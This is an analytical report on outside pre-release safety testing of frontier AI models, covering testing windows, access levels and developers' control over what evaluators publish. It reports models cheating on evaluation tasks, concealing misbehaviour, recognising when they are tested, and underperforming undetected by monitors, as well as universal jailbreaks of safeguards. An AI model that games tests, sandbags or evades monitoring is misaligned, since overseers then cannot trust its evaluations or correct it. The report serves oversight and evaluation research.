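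The centre had no permanent leader in November. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News (*AP sources*, 2026). This could get an urgent warning to the right people faster, but it also gives political staff a chance to influence which models the centre examines and what it concludes. An administration that wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones has a reason not to publicise flaws in American models.

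The NSA has a more specific conflict of interest. It protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is very good at finding software flaws is useful for both. The agency might prefer that some of those flaws stay unfixed for a while. Nothing public shows that it has used its early access this way, but the framework's secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

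Developers can also stop cooperating. CAISI's agreements and the August framework are both voluntary, so a company that expected a bad result could offer a shorter test or none. The administration has shown that it can put heavy pressure on a company, which makes refusal less likely. But case-by-case pressure is a poor substitute for a rule on which models the government must see and when.

Cantwell and Rounds's proposal for mandatory standards would address that weakness. It would not necessarily end the secrecy, because the government could keep the results of compulsory tests as private as it now keeps those of voluntary ones. For most of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations, the public doesn't know which model CAISI tested, what it found or whether the developer changed anything. A developer can still tell customers that the US government tested its model, but the customers can't judge how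 meaningful the test was.

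## How long do testers have before release?

Outside testers usually get some time with a model before release, and most of the access windows on public record last between one and four weeks. As far as press reports show, UK AISI had no time with the models that Anthropic and OpenAI launched on 22 September 2026. The developer also needs part of the access window to fix the problems testers find. If testers have a model for the seven days before launch and use all seven, the developer has no time left for repairs.

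### The windows on record

The fullest list of access windows, by miclchen, runs from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 and omits tests of unknown length. An AI model drafted the list, so its entries need checking. The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, match METR's log, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 match Anthropic's system card. Most of the other entries rest on passages that miclchen quotes from system cards and METR's reports. The last two rows of the table come from press coverage, including eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A dash marks a missing figure.

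| Model | Tester | First access or test | Time spent testing | Results delivered | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | August 2022 at the earliest | – | – | 14 March 2023 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Outside groups | – | "A number of weeks" | – | February 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Red teamers | Early March 2024 | About 2.5 months before release | – | 13 May 2024 |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 6 days | – | 12 September 2024 |
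| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | About 1 week | – | February 2025 |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | 7 days | – | February 2025 |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | 3 weeks | – | 16 April 2025 |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 3 weeks | 1 August 2025 (preliminary) | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 1 week at most | – | 29 September 2025 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 2 weeks | 14 November 2025 (preliminary) | 19 November 2025 |
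| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 8 days | – | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | 1 week | – | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | – | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | 1 week | – | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | – | No formal assessment | 5 February 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 8 days | – | April 2026 |
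| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | 0 | – | By September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | UK AISI | None before release | 0 | – | 22 September 2026 |

The date the results were delivered is public for only two of these tests, both by METR. For the others, outsiders can at best work out the longest time the developer could have had to respond.

The figures also measure different things. OpenAI ran its red teaming of GPT-4o over the ten weeks, but an individual red teamer may have had the model for a few days. Google's testers had a checkpoint from February 2024 for "a number of weeks", but miclchen dates the release to the same month, so some of the testing probably happened after release. OpenAI reported that METR's work on o3 spanned 15 days, while METR reported three weeks. These figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

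One of miclchen's citations looks wrong. The list credits "Stein et al." with the statement that UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the same sentence is in the first footnote of the paper by Charnock and colleagues, who elsewhere say the testers had one week. The dates in the table don't depend on this citation.

Little has been published about how long testers had with the newest models. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and published its findings on 26 June without access dates. Anthropic quotes METR's assessment of Mythos 5 at length, also without dates. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluation reports METR produced with developers, none of which covers a Google model. The list also omits METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, which Anthropic mentions in its system cards. The table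 can't be read as an industry average, since a developer that gives testers three days has little reason to advertise it.

### Two windows in business days

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August. It had 17 business days, counting both dates. OpenAI launched the model on 7 August, so it had three full business days to act on those results.

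If OpenAI's three days count as testing time, the total is 20 business days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR may have kept testing during those three days, but it isn't clear that it still had access.

Three days is enough time to postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and check that the retraining worked. OpenAI didn't need to do any of this in response to METR's evaluation, because METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose the risks it had tested for. According to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that greater access and better methods had allowed a more meaningful evaluation than METR had managed with earlier models.

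UK AISI had much less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an arrangement Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". The testers got an early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model the next Monday, which left five business days for both testing and repairs. Three days of testing, as UK AISI later did with Opus 4.6, would have left Anthropic two business days to respond, and testing until Friday evening would have left only the weekend.

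Other developers' response times are about the same. METR stopped testing o1-preview on a Monday and OpenAI launched it that Thursday, leaving two business days in between. OpenAI also had two business days between METR's preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the launch. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 ended at most one business day before release. The exception is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks after SecureBio finished testing.

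Claude Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long a serious repair takes. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, and three days later the White House restricted it because of a hacking-related jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with the problem addressed. That took 19 days, or 12 full business days. Some of that time presumably went on persuading the government, so the technical work may have been much quicker. Even so, a developer with two business days left before release would have had to fix such a flaw several times faster than Anthropic did.

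Fixes to safeguards also need testing. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its outside red teamers had confirmed the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). But UK AISI could not verify the final configuration before launch.

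### What fills the time

METR published an unusually detailed log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early checkpoint on Tuesday 4 November 2025. The next day it got a version that displayed the model's reasoning and sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether anything in training might have taught the model to hide information. METR received a second checkpoint on Friday. OpenAI answered the most important questions the following Monday and told METR on Tuesday that the second checkpoint was the final one.

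On Wednesday OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent its preliminary report on Friday. All the results METR published date from after the warning, except for some clearly labelled ones from the early checkpoint. METR had nine weekdays before the preliminary report, but only the last three came after OpenAI disclosed the bug.

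Before testing a model, evaluators must connect it to a scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and work through a long task. OpenAI's interface lacked a setting that METR's scaffold would have used, so each step took more tokens. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest limit so far.

Testers then have to get the model to perform at its best, since a poor setup can make it seem harmless. METR tried OpenAI's own scaffold and another simple one. Both appeared to do worse than METR's scaffold, but METR did not manage to compare them exactly during the assessment.

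The main test used 170 tasks, mostly in software, for which METR had estimates of how long a skilled person needs. METR used the results to calculate the model's "time horizon", the length of task that it completes half the time. This came to 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to nearly 6 hours.

That estimate required a lot of reading. METR's staff went through failed attempts and found seven tasks that were faulty or ambiguous. Excluding them raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimate by about an hour. METR also examined 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning and found no signs that it was underperforming on purpose, but considered the sample too small for a confident conclusion.

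By the following summer, cheating had become a much bigger obstacle. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted such attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement and relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-run trend in AI progress.

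METR was short of tasks hard enough for Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its most difficult tasks, hoping to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for METR to set one. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

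A longer access window would only partly solve this. Zach Stein-Perlman roughly estimated that developing a proper set of automated tests would take 10,000 hours of work, or about six months for ten people. Evaluators therefore have to build most of their tests before the model arrives and use the window to adapt them. Charnock and colleagues argue that even adapting them is hard in three weeks or less. In that time, testers can try ordinary prompts and existing benchmarks, which catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong.

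Short tests are therefore much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out. Six hours were enough to find a hole in GPT-5.5's safeguards. Testing without finding a jailbreak could not have proved that the safeguards had no holes, however long it lasted, although a month of failed attempts is better evidence than an afternoon of them.

### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. Apollo therefore had at most eight business days before release, and miclchen notes that Apollo indicated its actual testing time was shorter.

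Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, meaning no blatant case of the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. But the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test. That makes its good behaviour weak evidence, because it may act differently when it thinks nobody is checking. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much more without substantial new experiments, which would take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in their summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

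UK AISI tested the same model over three working days and did publish findings. It saw no attempts to sabotage AI safety research. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of its test interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. Yet when the testers showed it two conversations and asked which was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

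UK AISI warned that this complicated its results, and that the model might sabotage research very rarely or only when confident of getting away with it. It had much the same worry as Apollo and chose to report its results with caveats. This was reasonable, especially since it could compare the model with its predecessors on the same tasks. But Apollo's answer is hard to misread, whereas a hurried reader of UK AISI's report will remember "no instances of research sabotage" and forget the caveats.

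Apollo's difficulty was partly time and partly method. Another month would have helped only if Apollo had used it to devise tests that the model didn't recognise, which Anthropic agreed was difficult. Apollo could hardly have attempted that in the ten days between the second checkpoint and the launch. Anthropic wrote that it remained interested in outside testing by Apollo and others. It published the empty result, which developers don't have to do, and released the model on or close to schedule.

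### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, both for its own staff and for outside groups, who also had fewer resources than before. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. One person testing the new models called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

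The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as fine-tuning a model to see whether it could then help make a biological weapon, but had run them only on older, weaker models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

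The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the change. Six months was roughly the length of OpenAI's whole programme for GPT-4, not the time each expert had with the model. By the same measure, the outside testing of o3 may also have lasted months, since OpenAI began inviting safety researchers to apply in December 2024 and released the model in April. METR had about three weeks with o3, but some other testers could easily have had only days. METR's seven days with GPT-4.5, two months earlier, also fit the newspaper's account well.

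Testing windows haven't shrunk steadily since. OpenAI gave METR four weeks with GPT-5 that same summer, and later about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Smaller updates may need less testing, which would explain some of the difference. It wouldn't explain why UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6. Anthropic called that model comparable to its predecessor on most safety measures, but the model's awareness of being tested was harder to assess.

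### Do developers need short windows?

The people who spoke to the Financial Times blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Competition does put pressure on testing time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so a four-week test would have taken up 40% of the interval. But outside testing can overlap with the developer's own final checks, and OpenAI allowed four weeks for GPT-5 despite the same competition. Competition explains why a developer won't lengthen its testing windows alone, but it doesn't affect whether five days are enough to find a danger. A minimum that applied to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of testing for longer.

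Leaks are another worry, though Charnock and colleagues consider them unlikely and suggest guarding against them with accounts that expire automatically and logs of each tester's activity. The risk probably depends more on how many people have access, and to which version, than on whether they have it for one week or three. Simon Willison had GPT-5 for two weeks before launch, while UK AISI had Sonnet 4.5 for one. A version without safeguards is more sensitive than the one Willison tried, which is a reason to guard the more sensitive version closely and give testers more time with the ordinary one.

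The best argument for short windows is that the model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues concede that testers who start a month before launch may examine something quite different from what the public gets. The bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a late problem can undermine earlier test results. But early results can also remain valid. UK AISI later confirmed that its findings on Opus 4.6 appeared to apply to the final model. METR gave both an early and a later checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each, and both checkpoints failed every time.

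Testers can deal with a changing model by starting on an early checkpoint, fixing their software and weakest tests, and then repeating the important tests on the final version. This takes more computing and staff time but needn't delay the launch. The developer has to freeze the model a few days before release and disclose any later changes.

Heidecke is right about automation for tests that already exist. A computer can run hundreds of tasks overnight, and METR's staff could use a monitor instead of reading most of those 385 attempts closely. The monitor had caught 95% of earlier examples of known cheating. But about half of what it flagged turned out to be innocent, so people still had to judge the flagged attempts. Automation also didn't speed up OpenAI's answers to METR's questions, and running more of the same tests would not have helped Apollo with a model that recognised them.

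Evaluators can do some of the slow work between launches. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them, for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. A month later, in its quick look at Mythos 5, METR used what it knew about the earlier models to help judge whether the new one was roughly on trend. That knowledge would have helped less if Mythos 5 had been able to do something no earlier model could.

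## How deeply can testers look into a model?

A tester who has four weeks with a model but only a customer's access may miss a danger that a tester with deeper access finds in days. Charnock and colleagues therefore describe access by what the tester can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the test may take. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

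| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters the tester can switch off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal the tester sets, direct access to the filters |
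| Information | Standing instructions and tools, sensitive topics in the training data, how the filters work and perform, brief statements about internal tests | Settings used when the model runs, detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

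Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to their reading of the EU's code of practice. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for models much more capable than their predecessors, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the result. Most publicly recorded access windows are too short even for AL1.

### What each step reveals

When a chatbot doesn't explain how to grow a pathogen, it may lack the information, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the request. Testers can tell which if they have a helpful-only version (one not trained to refuse) and can switch off the filters. The Spanish team that tested o3-mini had neither kind of access, so it couldn't tell.

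AL1 also includes the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or held back, but the reasoning may show which it was. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating.

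Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful, however. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to do this, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

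At AL2, testers can also fine-tune the model, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. This shows what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning. At AL3, testers also see activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, and gradients, which show how a small change to the input or the model would change the output. With gradients, a program can search systematically for a prompt that defeats the safeguards.

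The developer's own records help testers interpret what they see. At AL1, the developer may do no more than confirm or deny something about its internal tests. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR that its internal findings did not contradict METR's. A tester with the full transcripts could check whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test. Written answers can still be useful. METR reports that OpenAI's replies to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its GPT-5 results were not misleading.

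### How many tries does a rare answer take?

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time. A tester with black-box access has to keep repeating the request until the answer appears. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 300 tries, since the chance of getting only harmless answers (0.99 to the power of the number of tries) first falls below 5% at 299. If the model gives the harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, the tester needs about 30,000 tries for that one request. At that rate, if customers made such requests a million times a day, the harmful answer would appear about 100 times a day.

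Testers who can see a model's output probabilities can calculate how likely it is to give a particular answer in one pass through the model, without waiting for that answer to appear. A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. If a five-token answer has token probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the model will give exactly that answer 1% of the time.

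Checking the probability of an answer works best when the answer is short and fixed. A model can word the same dangerous instructions in thousands of ways, and Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, caution that the probability of one wording may not reflect how likely the model is to give useful instructions. If the model reasons before it answers, the probability also depends on that reasoning. The interface can also limit testers. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek have offered customers probabilities, but only for the tokens the model chose. A tester with that interface can't look up the probability of a sentence the model didn't write.

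Testers who can see probabilities can also use them to forecast risk across more requests than they test. Jones and colleagues used samples of 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000. For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, 86% of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. These forecasts are rough, but a tester who had only seen 900 harmless answers could not have made one.

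In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testers can miss by trying each request only once. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to get round their safeguards. On a single try, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. An automated judge scored the answers, and even rare mistakes would add up over so many tries. But the same judge flagged harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably explain only a small part of Llama's figure.

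Angell and colleagues used access to models' internals to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers. They altered the model's activations so that it gave such answers more often, sampled from the altered version, and then corrected for the alteration. For example, if the altered version gives a certain answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.01% of the time, each appearance counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate a rate of around 1 in 10,000. This would most help a tester who has only a week.

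### Does deeper access change the results?

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. At the time, outside tests of leading closed models were mainly black-box. They argued that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter and can show that a model has a fault but can't show that it has none.

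One of the paper's examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' political views. The auditor could read many conversations and find no pandering, but the next conversation might be different. If the auditor instead trains a program to detect the user's politics from the model's activations, and the program fails, then the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics. That is much stronger evidence that it won't pander to them. The paper reviews earlier research and includes no new experiment comparing the types of access.

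In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a small open model, Llama-3-8B, forget hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that only changed the prompt and six that altered the model's internals or weights. The original model answered 70% of the test questions correctly. After the most successful forgetting method, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this only to 28%, but the best attack on the internals or weights raised it to 66%. A black-box tester, who can only prompt the model, would have concluded that the knowledge was gone even though nearly all of it was still there.

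How much this matters depends on who can alter the model. Customers who can only type prompts might never recover the hidden knowledge, so the 66% would overstate the danger they pose. But it would be about right for someone who steals the model or downloads an open one. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning attacks usually did better than the best prompt attacks, so fine-tuning results give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt might achieve.

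Two other experiments provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal representations often revealed substantial bias where a black-box test showed little. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game organised by UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, in which testers looked for models that hid their abilities. The testers classified one of five models correctly when they could not train them, and two of five when they could.

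The best evidence that deeper access is not always better comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to admit to them. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. One of them used a second AI model to write many different openings for the target's answer, which the target then had to continue.

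White-box tools helped only with some models. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with tougher training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse, partly because it chased false leads. A tool that made models more "honest" also made them confess to faults they didn't have. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a human expert or a stronger AI might use the same tools better. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours deliberately, which they say may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

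In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. AuditBench gives Google's claim a little support, although the experiment concerned activations, not source code. Black-box tests also show how the system really behaves, which is why *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats them as the necessary minimum. On present evidence, deeper access helps most in finding suppressed abilities and measuring rare answers, while finding a hidden habit depends more on clever questioning.

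### What evaluators get now

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR doesn't list access to output probabilities, fine-tuning or activations, so its access to the model was roughly AL1.

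That was enough for METR to see the model cheating, and OpenAI told it about other incidents, including attempts to conceal misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that these faults were so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. But if a future model misbehaves less, testers will need to know whether it has improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers can't establish this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

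Government testers have been able to look more closely at safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with the filters' scores, design details and known weaknesses. Parts of this go beyond AL1. Charnock and colleagues assembled AL2 from separate precedents like this one and name no evaluator that received all of it. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model. Anthropic's plan to have outside evaluators work inside the company could change that.

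METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the four weeks from 16 February, drew on unusually broad information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was going. Charnock's levels barely cover internal use, even though a model can do harm inside the company before its release.

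The companies kept considerable control. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced both the exit option and how readily it challenged redactions. Four competitors might not have agreed to stricter terms for a first attempt, but these terms meant that any of them could have withdrawn after seeing what the findings were likely to be.

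### When the tested model is not the released one

However deep a test goes, its results apply to the version the tester had. After handing over a checkpoint, a developer may train the model further, change the filters, or release it with different tools and settings. More training could remove a fault the tester found or add an ability the tester had reported the model lacked.

METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, according to a METR note copied on the Longterm Wiki. It got the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that developers can provide one. Anthropic's own staff tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, with and without safety training, as well as the final release candidate. With the same series, outside testers could see which results changed between versions. Even testing the final checkpoint doesn't show for certain how the whole product will behave, because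 the developer can change the filters around the model up to launch day, as happened with GPT-5.5.

Models also change after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It proposes that every finding state the conditions it depends on and expire automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Without such a rule, readers can easily compare results from different versions of a model without realizing it. OpenAI notes in the Astra system card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch, so two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol may belong to two versions of it.

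### Theft, trade secrets and staff time

Developers have good reasons to be careful about granting deep access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester could use output probabilities to work out details such as a model's size, and that activations and gradients might let someone reconstruct parts of the model. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Testers who work for several developers might also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to.

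One remedy is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let testers run their experiments through a special interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, because testers can study the internals without being able to copy them. In another version, testers develop their experiments on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such an interface is hard to design because some combinations of internal numbers would let a tester calculate the model's weights. The developer therefore has to be able to refuse certain requests. Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over refusals, since a developer could otherwise cite security whenever a request was inconvenient.

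Testers could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do on site. This gives them more freedom than an interface does and makes leaks less likely, but they have to travel and work under supervision. Confidentiality agreements reduce the remaining risk of leaks, but Casper and colleagues doubt that contracts alone would bind visitors as firmly as employees. They also note that AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, so a developer's own staff may be more likely than a visiting auditor to take its secrets to a competitor.

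Encryption and sealed computing environments could one day let testers examine a model or its training data without either side exposing its secrets. Charnock and colleagues say these tools are still too slow for very large computations and too cumbersome to run. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance and considers the highest two unachievable for now. At one of those two, auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer.

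These protections take staff time, which developers already say is short. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single contact person for each test and standard terms, so the two sides don't have to negotiate each arrangement from scratch. They think developers could offer AL2 today with existing safeguards. That seems right for output probabilities and fine-tuning, which some developers have already sold to ordinary customers. It is less clear that developers could offer 20 business days of testing, because they would have to start outside tests earlier or release models later.

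## Who controls what testers may publish, and who pays them?

The more a tester sees inside an AI company, the more secrets the company wants to keep out of the tester's report. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators deeper access than before and negotiated with them over what they could publish.

A developer can influence what the public learns from a test without changing the result. It can choose a tester it expects to be sympathetic, pay for the work, demand changes to the report, remove evidence from it, or give its next model to a different tester.

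### Choosing testers, and inviting them back

Developers pick most of their outside testers and can leave one out. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. The White House may have been behind that decision, as it was behind a similar one later that month.

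Testers' hope of being invited back can also affect what they write. METR was unusually frank about this in its Frontier Risk Report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

A careful evaluator would drop an indefensible claim anyway. Avoiding comparisons hurts readers more, because a customer or regulator would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. METR stands by its conclusions but thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public.

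### Veto, redaction and comment

Suppose a tester finds that a model concealed its mistakes in 12 of 200 tasks, and that it began doing so after a change in its training. A developer with a veto can stop the whole report. A developer with the right to redact can delete the passage about training, and perhaps the numbers, but the tester can still publish the conclusion that the model conceals mistakes. A developer with only the right to comment can argue that 3 of the 12 cases were caused by faults in the test, but the tester decides whether to change anything.

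If a developer can redact only trade secrets, the tester's report may lose a few details. A right to redact all non-public information covers nearly everything the tester learns inside the company, so the tester may have to publish a verdict with little evidence. Readers then need to know that the developer removed something and how much the verdict depended on it.

The sample contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to get its written approval before they publish, which amounts to a veto. The four clauses for academic applicants in 2024 included no such requirement. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved detailed reports from METR, Apollo Research and Irregular. But the published terms don't limit OpenAI to those two reasons for refusing. They also make the contract confidential, so a tester could not have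 told readers about the veto before OpenAI disclosed it.

The veto can also continue after launch. The clauses treat any version of a model that was never released, and its outputs, as confidential. If a tester finds that an early checkpoint gives good advice on making explosives, and OpenAI fixes this before launch, the tester still needs permission to publish the finding. One of the sample clauses ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably be out of date. So the public mostly depends on OpenAI to learn what outside testing changed.

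The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report approved the non-public evidence that METR disclosed, but its conclusions did not need their approval. METR says the companies "had no editorial control", but by that definition a company can still decide how much of the evidence the public sees.

### The promises of September and the talks of October

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic was committing to the step immediately, whatever its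 competitors did.

Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

However, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to competitors. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

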